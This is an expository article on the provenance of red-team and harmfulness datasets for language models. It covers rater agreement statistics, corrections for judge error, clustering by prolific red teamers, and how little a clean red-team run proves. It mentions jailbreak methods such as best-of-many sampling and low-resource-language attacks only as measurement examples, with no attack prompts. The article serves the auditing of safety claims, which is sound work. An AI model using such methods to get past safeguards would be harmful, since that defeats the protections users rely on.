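# Documenting Who Made and Rated Red-Team Datasets, So That Safety Claims Can Be Audited

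## Red-team datasets and the people behind their labels

Red teaming a language model means trying to make it produce harmful output. The name comes from military war games, where a "red team" thought like the enemy to expose the weak points of a plan. Computer-security specialists later adopted the term for simulated break-ins. Attacks on chatbots are mostly conversation. In the usual exercise, as Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe it in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, someone organises a group of critical thinkers, gives them access to the system, invites them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and then analyses the evidence to repair the model and test its successors. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), however, reports no consensus on the scope or structure of such exercises, or on the criteria for assessing them.

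A red teamer is a person who makes these attempts. A rater is a person who judges whether a prompt or response is harmful, or how harmful it is. Often a word filter, a classifier or another language model serves as an automated judge instead of a person.

A red-team dataset holds attacks, as single prompts or whole conversations, usually with a label for whether each attack succeeded. A harmfulness dataset holds prompts or responses labelled safe or harmful, and many of its entries may involve no attack. In practice, the two types overlap a good deal. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, compare four widely used collections. The smallest, AdvBench, has 500 adversarial strings. BeaverTails has 30,207 question-and-answer pairs, and the set Anthropic released in 2022 has about 38,000 human-made entries.

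### What the labels are for

Developers use labelled red-team datasets to train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and to train guardrail models, separate programs that screen what a chatbot writes. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that the labels also supply reward signals during training and are used again in evaluation, so a mistake about what counts as harmful can affect both. For example, they note that many safety datasets give a user's prompt and a model's response a single safe-or-unsafe label. A rater who is supposed to judge the response may react to the prompt instead, and mark a polite refusal as unsafe because the request was vile.

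Developers and academics also use the data to test models. They replay the attacks against a system and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that a rater or automated judge counts as successful. Developers have reason to publicize a lower rate than last year's model had, and they can do so in the model report (also called a system card or model card), the document they publish with a model to describe its tests. Regulators also take an interest in red teaming. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked, defined AI red teaming and required it of companies developing foundation models. Singh and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act obliges developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to disclose their adversarial testing.

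Researchers count attempts in very different ways when they calculate an attack's success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a comparison by Huang and colleagues of two jailbreaking methods, which are ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. The first method scored 89% and the second 31%. For the first, the experimenters drew 392 responses to each harmful request, picked the one that a scoring model ranked highest, and counted a success if the judge called that response harmful. For the second, they drew a single response. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99^392) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues took ordinary harmful requests, with no jailbreak, and sampled 50 responses to each from an older Llama 2 model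 at a high randomness setting, they got a "success rate" of 83%.

Details about who made and rated a dataset matter little when red teaming is used only to prove that a failure exists. A single transcript with working instructions for something dangerous is enough proof for any reader competent to check the instructions. The details matter more when a paper reports failure rates, and most when it compares them, because the reader then has to trust thousands of judgements that someone else made.

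### Who did what

Four roles stand behind each label, and a dataset's documentation may identify some and leave out others.

Every red-team dataset relies on a definition of harm that someone wrote. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues held 22 interviews with people who make or reuse these datasets, and found that those who built on an existing dataset mostly kept its categories. Two interviewees made choices that can change a model's score. One favoured requests for illegal advice over fake news about celebrities, judging them more severe. Another removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a standard benchmark, because the labels did not fit his understanding of copyright violation.

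Red-team datasets record people's attacks on a model. One interviewee ran competitions that produced more than two million interactions, and another held sessions in Spanish and Basque. An attack that fails when a bored amateur tries it may succeed for a chemist, so a low success rate partly reflects who the attackers were.

People or programs rate the results of red-teaming. Eight of the 22 interviewees included human evaluation or inspection, and most interviewees reported no specific criterion for choosing raters. One hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and another described his raters as well educated, with a good understanding of English. Fifteen of the 22 were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so the interviews are better evidence about academic datasets than about what large developers do internally. Who decided what counts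 as harmful still matters when the judge is automated, because its ratings depend on its builders' definition of harm and on the people who rated its training data.

Adjudication means settling the cases on which raters disagree. A senior colleague or an expert may decide them, but commonly the dataset's makers just apply a rule such as majority vote. The result is the aggregated label, the only verdict that most users of the dataset see.

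A dataset's provenance record covers who wrote and rated the data, their instructions and expertise, how far they agreed, and how quality was controlled. This differs from the provenance of the text, which covers where the words came from and under what licence others may use them. For example, RealToxicityPrompts, an early test set, took 100,000 prompts from web text and scored them with Perspective API, an automated toxicity classifier. Tracing every sentence to its web page would not reveal whose idea of toxicity the scores reflect.

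### One rule or many opinions

One researcher interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had trouble deciding whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law where he worked differed from the law at home. If two of three raters call such a prompt harmful, whether the third has made a mistake depends on the project's instructions.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes prescriptive from descriptive annotation. Prescriptive annotation asks raters to apply one rule, set out in guidelines, whether or not they agree with it. Descriptive annotation asks them for their own views. If one rater disagrees with the others under the prescriptive approach, either the rater misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines do not cover the case, and someone should retrain the rater or rewrite the guidelines.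 Under the descriptive approach, the dissenting rating may be exactly what the project set out to collect, and a majority vote discards it. The rating may also be a mistake, and a drawback of descriptive annotation is that it provides no reference answer for telling mistakes from sincere views.

An experiment by Röttger and colleagues shows how much instructions affect agreement between raters. They randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group was asked whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second was given detailed guidelines and asked whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The third was asked the same question as the second but given only a short definition. Average agreement between raters was 73.9% in the first group, 93.7% in the second and 72.5% in the third. Fleiss'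 kappa, a statistic explained below, was 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15.

The third group had a definition, yet its members agreed no better than people giving their personal opinion. Printing a two-line definition of "harmful" in a dataset paper and stating that raters applied it therefore does not establish that they all applied the same rule. Röttger and colleagues call such data an "undesirable middle ground", neither a survey of beliefs nor a consistent policy. Their raters labelled tweets, not chatbot answers, and raters might need less guidance to agree about bomb recipes than about insults. The second group's consistency does not make its guidelines right, but publishing guidelines lets outsiders see the rule and dispute it.

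Oesterling and colleagues divide the causes of disagreement more finely. Raters may misunderstand the task or make mistakes, which calls for training and quality control. The policy may be ambiguous, which calls for clearer wording. For example, a ban on "offensive language" leaves open whether a teacher may quote some. Or the raters may hold different values, which calls for deliberation about whose view should count. They concede that the last two causes are often hard to separate, since clarifying a policy usually means taking a side. A majority vote treats all three alike, and an outsider who sees only the aggregated label cannot tell which one caused the disagreement.

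### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. Its weakness is that raters who label most things "safe" will agree most of the time even if they pay no attention. Chance-corrected statistics allow for this, and most share one formula, which Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, set out:

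kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, and the numerator is the improvement the raters achieved. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance would give.

The statistics differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, uses how often each rater gives each label. If one says "harmful" 10% of the time and the other 30%, they would both say it on 3% of items by chance. Fleiss' kappa allows more raters. It calculates the share of rater pairs that match on each item, so two votes for "harmful" and one for "safe" give one matching pair out of three. It then averages these shares over all items and estimates chance agreement from everyone's labels pooled together. Krippendorff's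 alpha divides observed disagreement by the disagreement expected by chance, then subtracts the result from 1. It can handle missing ratings, and it can treat the gap between "mildly harmful" and "severely harmful" as smaller than the gap between "safe" and "severely harmful". With plain categories and no missing ratings, it gives almost the same result as Fleiss' kappa.

Take two raters who each read the same 100 model responses:

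| | Rater B: harmful | Rater B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: harmful | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A: safe | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 responses, so raw agreement is 90%. Each of them says "harmful" 10% of the time and "safe" 90% of the time. By chance they would both say "harmful" on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of responses and both say "safe" on 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%, which makes chance agreement 82%. Cohen's kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 ≈ 0.44. Fleiss' kappa is also 0.44 because both raters use each label equally often, and Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects slightly for the small sample, is 0.45.

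So 90% and 0.44 describe the same ratings, and a developer who publishes only the first makes the agreement look better. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) recommends computing agreement separately for each label, which shows the problem more directly. Agreement on "harmful" is twice the number of responses that both raters called harmful, divided by the total number of "harmful" labels they gave, which is 10 / 20, or 50%. For "safe" the figure is 170 / 180, or 94%. The raters agree very well about which responses are safe but poorly about which are harmful, and a safety test is meant to find the harmful ones.

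Kappa, however, depends on how common each label is as well as on how often raters agree. Kowalska and colleagues had data from two examiners who graded the left eyes of 60 dogs and agreed on 88% of them. Nearly all the eyes were acceptable, and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers altered the data so that acceptable and unacceptable eyes were about equally common, but kept agreement at 88%, kappa rose to 0.77. A low kappa on a dataset with few harmful items may therefore reflect their rarity as much as the raters' carelessness, and kappas from datasets with different shares of harmful items are not directly comparable.

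The verbal scales do not help much. On the most common one, 0.44 is "moderate", but James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus* that the scale's thresholds are not universally accepted, and urges researchers to report confidence intervals. With 100 responses, the usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.16 to 0.73 around 0.44, which spans most of the scale's categories. No value of kappa shows that the labels are correct, because two observers may share a prejudice, as Artstein and Poesio put it, and both be wrong.

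### What an outsider can check

Documentation for red-team datasets often omits four kinds of information about the red teamers and raters. The first is who they were, including how many there were, where they came from and how the project found them. The second is their expertise in the subject and the instructions they received. The third is how much they agreed, and the fourth is how the project controlled quality, through training, screening, attention checks, filtering or adjudication.

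These omissions matter because they determine whether an outsider can audit a safety claim by recomputing it, testing it, or at least putting bounds on it. Recomputing it requires the individual ratings, the rule for resolving disagreements between raters, and the definition of an attempt. Testing it requires less data but more description, because another team needs the raters' instructions and qualifications to re-rate a sample and see whether the result holds.

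Suppose the 100 responses above came from 100 attacks, and the developer reports an attack success rate of 10%. The rate would be 5% if both raters had to call a response harmful, and 15% if one was enough. An outsider can work out these bounds without seeing the responses, knowing only that there were two raters, that each called 10% of the responses harmful, and that they agreed on 90%. A competitor's model with a reported rate of 12% might then be more or less dangerous than this one, depending on how each company resolves disagreements between raters, which neither has published.

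Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define attack success rates ambiguously and omit the computation from their released code. The figures often can't be corrected afterwards, because that requires the original team to have logged its data in fine detail. The researchers had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs were not enough.

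## How missing rater information distorts safety estimates

### Rating errors

A rater can miss a harmful response or flag a safe one. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful responses that raters label harmful, and specificity is the share of truly safe responses that they label safe. If a model gives harmful answers at some true rate, the raters flag a share of those answers equal to their sensitivity. They also flag a share of the safe answers equal to 1 minus their specificity. The published rate is the sum of the two:

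observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Epidemiologists have long used this relation for screening tests, which make the same two kinds of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers.

Suppose two companies test their models on the same attacks, and each hires its own raters:

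| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of harmful answers | 5% | 8% |
| Raters' sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Raters' specificity | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Harmful answers that raters flag | 4.00% | 6.40% |
| Safe answers that raters flag | 4.75% | 0.92% |
| Observed rate | 8.75% | 7.32% |

Model A is safer but looks more dangerous, even though both pools of raters label more than 94% of answers correctly. Because 95% of A's answers are safe, raters who wrongly flag one safe answer in twenty produce more false flags than correct flags on A's real failures.

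Lee and colleagues show that the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when it is above. This threshold is 0.05 / 0.25, or 20%, for A's raters and 0.01 / 0.21, or about 4.8%, for B's. A's raters therefore overstate a true rate of 5%, while B's understate a true rate of 8%.

Anyone who knows the raters' error rates can undo the distortion by solving the equation for the true rate:

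true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978. For model A it gives 0.0375 / 0.75 = 5%, and for model B 0.0632 / 0.79 = 8%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that the formula requires that sensitivity and specificity not add up to exactly 1. If they do, raters flag harmful and safe answers equally often, so their labels carry no information about which answers are harmful.

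If a paper doesn't describe its quality control, readers can't work out the true rate of harmful answers from the observed rate, because they don't know the raters' sensitivity or specificity. An observed rate of 8.75% could mean a true rate of zero, if the raters wrongly flag 8.75% of harmless answers (a specificity of 0.9125). It could also mean a true rate of 17.5%, if the raters never flag harmless answers but catch only half of the harmful ones. Publishing a kappa would not show which true rate is correct, because raters who agree can still be wrong.

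Rough limits on the raters' error rates can be enough to rank two models when the gap between them is large. Suppose an auditor knows only that both rater pools have a sensitivity of at least 0.7 and a specificity of at least 0.95. An observed rate of 40% then means a true rate of at least 37%, and an observed rate of 10% means a true rate of at most 14%, so the ranking holds. If the observed rates are 8.75% and 7.32%, the true rates could be roughly 4% to 12.5% and 2% to 10.5%, and either model could be the safer one.

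Measuring the raters' error rates requires a calibration set, a sample of responses that both the raters and someone more reliable, such as a panel of experts, label. When harm is rare, the set needs many safe responses. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, checking A's raters on 100 safe and 100 harmful responses leaves a 95% margin of error of about 5.4 percentage points either side of the corrected 5%, however many attacks the company runs. With 1,000 safe responses, the margin falls to about 1.8 points, which is still uncomfortably wide when the two models differ by three points.

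Calibrating once and using the result for every model saves money, but it can make comparisons between models less accurate. If an auditor applied the error rates of A's raters to model B, the corrected figure for B would be 3.1%, and B would look even safer relative to A than before the correction. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this effect in real data, though on exam questions rather than harm. Gemma 3 answered a set of biology questions 4.8 percentage points more accurately than Qwen 2.5, but one automated judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero.

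Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. It was this wide because the correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which was only about 0.09 for Gemma, since the judge could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A different method, which starts from each model's own human-labelled answers and gives a weak judge less weight, got the direction right but overstated the gap. Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases. For red teaming, the lesson is to publish error rates for each model, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) does for its automated judge, although its reference labels came from red teamers who were not subject-matter experts.

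### A few prolific contributors

The usual margin of error assumes that each attack is an independent observation. Attacks by the same person are not, because people have habits and reuse what worked. Medical researchers face the same problem when they assign whole clinics, instead of individual patients, to a treatment. Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give the standard adjustment, the design effect:

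design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, which in red teaming is the number of attacks by each person. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation that lies between clusters. It is 0 when attacks by one person are no more alike than attacks by different people, and 1 when all of one person's attacks have the same outcome. Dividing the number of attacks by the design effect gives the effective number of independent observations.

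The formula assumes clusters of equal size. Rutterford and colleagues warn that using the mean size understates the effect when sizes vary, and in red teaming they vary enormously. The remedy is to weight m by contribution, which means counting, for each attack, how many attacks its author wrote, and averaging those counts over all the attacks.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a dataset released by Anthropic, with 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers. About 50 of them wrote about 80% of the attacks, or roughly 623 each, while the rest wrote roughly 28 each. Weighted by each group's share of the attacks, the mean number of attacks per person, m, is 0.8 × 623 + 0.2 × 28, or about 504. With an assumed intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 503 × 0.05, or about 26, which leaves about 1,500 effective observations. Using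 the plain average of 120 attacks per person would give about 5,600.

The result depends heavily on the correlation of 0.05, which is an assumption. A correlation of 0.01 would leave about 6,500 effective observations, and 0.20 would leave about 380. Most such correlations lie between 0.00 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, but those come from classrooms and could be a poor guide to crowdworkers attacking a chatbot. The calculation also spreads the 80% evenly over 50 people. If some of them wrote far more than others, the weighted m is higher, and any given correlation would leave fewer effective observations.

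Ganguli and colleagues report that red teamers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. The 95% margin on that figure would be half a percentage point if all 38,961 attacks were independent, but it is about 2.4 points if they are equivalent to only 1,500 independent attacks. Clustering alone does not bias the 35% figure, but ignoring it makes the figure look more certain than it is. A different 50 enthusiasts might have produced a different number.

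Missing rater information can distort comparisons between models much less than estimates for a single model. If the same people attack both models, their skill affects both rates and largely cancels out. Ganguli and colleagues assigned models at random, without telling the red teamers which one they faced. Some workers were much more effective than others, but the main results did not change significantly when the researchers reanalysed the data to control for this and for prolific workers. An outsider can repeat this kind of check only if the dataset includes a code for each contributor.

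### More items or more raters

A project that can afford 3,000 ratings could collect one on each of 3,000 responses or three on each of 1,000. For estimating an average harm rate, a simple model favours the larger set of responses. With N responses and K ratings of each, and a fresh rater every time:

variance of the average = (variation between responses) / N + (variation between raters of one response) / (N × K)

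The budget fixes N × K, so the second term stays the same however the project divides the ratings. The first term shrinks as N grows.

Some research on other kinds of text supports this. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, a 2024 study of how to rank machine-translation systems, rating every document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) also recommends against repeat judgements of the same summary. It adds that statistical power, the chance of detecting a real difference, also depends on the total number of raters and how evenly they share the work. A study with three raters has less power than one with 75, even if both collect the same number of judgements.

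*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, finding that for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item can make results more reproducible than fewer would. Much of the conflict arises because the studies measure different things. A single rating per response can be enough to estimate an average, but it cannot show whether people disagree about a response, and comparisons based on the spread of opinion need many ratings.

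In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) show that the number of ratings needed to tell two models apart depends heavily on the measure used. They resampled real ratings to simulate two models, one deliberately made worse, and looked for the smallest number of ratings that could distinguish them. With ratings drawn from a set of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by the same 123 people, 1,000 ratings were enough for a measure that compares the full distribution of ratings, at 100 per conversation. Accuracy against the most popular label required 5,000 ratings, at 40 per conversation. On a large set of social media comments, however, accuracy required only one rating per comment.

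The same simulations show a second problem with anonymous ratings. Raters usually label many items, so a harsh rater affects all of them. In the social media data, groups of raters had worked through batches of 20 comments. When Pandita and colleagues ignored this grouping, 500 ratings seemed enough to establish a difference in accuracy, but they needed 2,500 once they accounted for it. Without persistent rater identifiers, which show which ratings came from the same person, an analyst will tend to find differences between models significant too easily.

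Most projects collect three to five ratings per item and release the majority label. Voting helps when raters make independent mistakes. If three raters with the same error rates had judged each response in the example of models A and B, a majority vote would have raised sensitivity from 0.80 to about 0.90 and the specificity of A's raters from 0.95 to 0.993. The observed rates would have been 5.2% for A and 7.2% for B, which ranks the two models correctly.

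Majority voting makes labels less accurate when only a minority of raters can recognise the right answer. Suppose a response contains a dangerous chemical procedure that only 30% of raters would recognise. A single rater flags it 30% of the time, a majority of three 22% of the time, and a majority of five only 16%. Adding more raters of the same kind therefore makes the label more consistent but also more likely to be wrong. Inel, Draws and Aroyo point out in *Collect, Measure, Repeat* that majority voting can eliminate correct answers that only a few raters chose.

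Majority voting also hides how closely raters were divided. Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023), in *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, collected 40 ratings on each of 990 chatbot conversations. Raters split almost evenly on about a quarter of the conversations, with 15 to 25 votes on each side. If a conversation divides people exactly in half, three randomly chosen raters will all agree a quarter of the time, and a second panel of three has an even chance of reversing the majority label. Some of the division may come from individual raters being inconsistent. Of 19 people who took part in both rounds of the study, four months apart, 11 contradicted their own earlier answers at least ten times.

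### When attack success rates can be compared

Even with perfect raters, some attack success rates would not be comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial is an estimate for all the patients who might take the drug. They define that probability by the criterion for success, the range of harmful goals the test is supposed to represent, and the conditions under which the attackers work, such as their resources and knowledge of the system.

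They then give two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence requires that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Red-teaming papers fail this condition when they compare the best of 392 responses with a single response, which is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Measurement validity requires that each published rate accurately measures its probability. If either condition fails, a larger sample does not fix the problem.

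The choice of prompts can undermine validity before anyone rates a response. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 "harmful" prompts from a jailbreak study by Chu and colleagues, who had written them to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven that were borderline, and two that were clearly harmless. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate above 80% in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and took it as a sign that the models broke an explicit prohibition. A model that answers harmless questions looks unsafe on such a test, and readers have little reason to suspect this if they don't know who wrote the prompts or how they were checked.

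An attack's measured success rate can depend more on how success is defined than on the attack itself. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open-weight models. Attacks written in languages with little training data succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by keyword matching, but 2.7% of the time when scored by a language model using a stricter rubric. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two other attacks.

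Chouldechova and colleagues also show why using the same judge for both models and reporting its overall accuracy is not enough. In their example, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Yet one system appears to fail 46% of the time and the other 60%. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, against 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. The judge is wrong equally often on both systems, but more of its mistakes on the second are false alarms.

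Automated judges can make more errors on some models than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models. Error rates can also vary by attack method, since some attacks produce nonsense that a judge mistakes for compliance. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers adjusted for false alarms. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want papers to report judge performance separately for each system and attack method.

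They also warn that all the formulas above depend on a definition of what counts as harmful. Sensitivity and specificity are meaningless without one, and descriptive annotation leaves that definition to each rater.

### What a clean result proves

Developers sometimes report that a test produced no harmful outputs at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result is worth. If a model gives harmful answers at a true rate p, and the prompts are independent, the chance of seeing none in n prompts is (1 − p) to the power n:

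| True rate | Chance of a clean result, 520 prompts | Chance of a clean result, 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance to about 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

Kaur's largest public test suite has 2,100 prompts. A clean result on a few hundred prompts is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000, which could still be alarming if the failure is help with a biological weapon. Kaur argues against dismissing benchmarks altogether. A clean run of 520 prompts divides the odds that a model fails 1% of the time, rather than 0.5%, by about 14. The same run divides the odds of a 0.1% failure rate, rather than 0.05%, by only 1.3.

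Comparing two models takes more data than assessing one. By Kaur's calculation, a 520-prompt benchmark has a 22.6% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. An 80% chance requires about 3,679 prompts for each model. All these figures assume independent observations, but results from prompts that share a template are correlated, as are results from attacks that share an author. With 25 prompts per template and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so the benchmark's effective sample size is less than a third of its prompt count.

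The calculation also depends on the scoring rule, because p is the rate of whatever the rule counts as harm. A stricter rule that flags borderline answers raises p, and can make a category testable with a benchmark of practical size. An insensitive judge lowers p, and can make the category untestable. Zero flags in 520 prompts puts a 95% upper limit of 0.57% on the rate at which the judge flags answers. If the judge catches only a fifth of harmful answers, the limit on the true rate is five times as high, about 2.9%, and a model that fails 1% of the time has a 35% chance of a clean result instead of 0.5%. If nobody has measured the judge's sensitivity, the result sets no upper limit on the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about an automated judge that monitors AI agents handling transactions, where a reported rate of 0% gives no information about the true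 rate without independent human data.

The red teamer's skill similarly affects how much evidence a failed attack provides. Kaur asks how often a given attack procedure would succeed against a dangerous model, and how often against an acceptable one. If the answers are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign divides the odds that the model is dangerous by nine. If they are 90% and 85%, it divides them by only 1.5, and five failed campaigns together provide less evidence than the single one in the first case. An amateur who would fail against both models provides no evidence by failing. When an expert adapts each of a hundred prompts to the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial.

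An attack success rate alone does not provide these two numbers. Evaluators can estimate the first by running the procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the red teamers succeed against them. The second number is harder to obtain because it requires a model that everyone accepts as safe enough. Kaur's 90% and 10% are illustrations, and no one has published measured values for any red-teaming procedure. Until someone does, readers who know the red teamers' expertise, time and tools can at least judge whether their failure is surprising.

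### Omissions and the direction of bias

The table lists how each omission can mislead a reader. "Unknown" means that the direction cannot be worked out without the missing information itself.

| What the documentation omits | How it distorts the conclusion | Direction of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' error rates and quality control | False alarms add to the observed rate and missed harms subtract from it | Unknown; too high if harm is rare enough for false alarms to outnumber misses, otherwise too low |
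| Error rates for each model or attack method | The judge or raters treat the two sides of a comparison differently | Unknown; can reverse a ranking |
| Raters' expertise | Raters miss technical harms, or mistake useless instructions for dangerous ones | Unknown; misses make the model look safer, false alarms less safe |
| Raters' instructions and the definition of harm | Two rates measure different things | Unknown |
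| Individual ratings and agreement | A majority vote removes minority judgements and hides close votes | Too low where only a minority recognises the harm; otherwise unknown |
| Rater identifiers | Analysts treat many ratings by one person as independent | None on the rate itself; differences look more certain than they are |
| Number of red teamers and each one's share of attacks | A few people's habits dominate the data | Unknown for the rate; margins of error too narrow |
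| Red teamers' skill, time and tools | Weak attacks fail against dangerous models too | Model looks safer than it would against stronger attackers; unknown when comparing models that different teams attacked |
| Who wrote the prompts and how anyone checked them | Harmless requests count as harmful ones, or the prompts leave out serious harms | Unknown |
| Number of attempts per request | More attempts give more chances of at least one success | Higher with more attempts; unknown in a comparison if neither side reports the number |

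## What surveys of published papers find missing

Several research groups have counted how often papers leave this information out. Nearly all the counts come from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with text, and most of the raters they cover judged translations, summaries, sentiment or the like rather than harm. The counts are still relevant because safety datasets come largely from the same field. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets in *SafetyPrompts* and found that nearly half had appeared at NLP conferences.

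### The largest count

*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines papers published from 2018 to 2025 at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for natural language processing. Of the papers whose titles or abstracts contained any of 34 phrases, such as "human evaluation", 1,603 described annotation by people. The researchers counted annotation tasks instead of papers, because a single paper may use doctors for one job and crowdworkers for another. They defined a task as one set of instructions applied to one set of data, and recorded 26 categories of information about each of the 2,667 tasks they found.

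Gemini 3.1 Pro, a language model, read the papers. To check its work, a team of 12 coded 41 papers by hand, with at least two people coding each paper, and then settled their disagreements. Averaged over the categories, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.606 between the model and the settled labels and 0.585 between two people working independently. This comparison slightly favors the model, because the people were compared with each other rather than with the settled labels. When the model was compared with the individual coders' original answers, its alpha was 0.602, but its raw agreement was 74.8%, below the 79.2% between people. The team started with 61 papers and dropped those whose tasks were too complicated or too hard to count, so some of the papers the model read were harder than those in the check.

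The percentages below follow from the counts in the study's appendix.

| Information the paper gives about a task | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the raters came from | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Total number of raters | 49% | 68% | 63% |
| Number of raters per item | 69% | 63% | 65% |
| Whether raters were paid | 37% | 63% | 56% |
| Exact rate or amount of pay | 18% | 32% | 28% |
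| Raters' level of expertise, where stated | 27% | 54% | 47% |
| An agreement statistic | 34% | 42% | 40% |
| Guidelines good enough to repeat the task | 20% | 40% | 34% |
| Filtering of ratings or raters afterwards | 28% | 24% | 25% |
| Raters' language proficiency | 18% | 26% | 24% |
| How disagreements were resolved | 23% | 24% | 24% |
| Training | 13% | 21% | 19% |
| Raters' country of residence | 12% | 15% | 14% |
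| Raters' gender | 1% | 8% | 6% |
| Raters' age | 1% | 7% | 5% |

For expertise, Kunilovskaya and colleagues give a much higher figure, 86.5%, second only to recruitment at 90.4%. The difference comes from 1,061 tasks that the model classed as needing no special knowledge, such as judging whether a sentence reads fluently. The study counts expertise as reported for these tasks even if the paper never mentions it. Among the tasks where expertise could matter, papers gave a level of expertise for 1,245, which is 78% of them and 47% of all tasks. Expertise was also one of the hardest categories to code, and two people reading the same paper chose the same level only 52% of the time.

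The education figure has a similar problem. The study counts education as reported for 1,064 tasks (40%), but it instructed the model to mark education as reported whenever the model judged the raters to be highly expert. There were 855 such tasks, so this rule alone could account for four-fifths of the count. Papers rarely reported other personal details, and gave raters' political orientation for only 15 of 2,667 tasks.

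About 40% of tasks come with an agreement statistic. Some of the others had only one rater, so agreement couldn't be measured. The appendix also lists an agreement *value* as reported for more than 99% of tasks, which is almost certainly a coding error, since a paper can't give the value of a statistic it doesn't use. The true share is probably no higher than 40%, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues themselves list agreement values among the details that papers often omit.

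Papers describe a way of resolving disagreements for only 24% of tasks, and about half of those tasks used a majority vote. The other 76% include tasks that had a single rater and tasks where the researchers averaged the scores.

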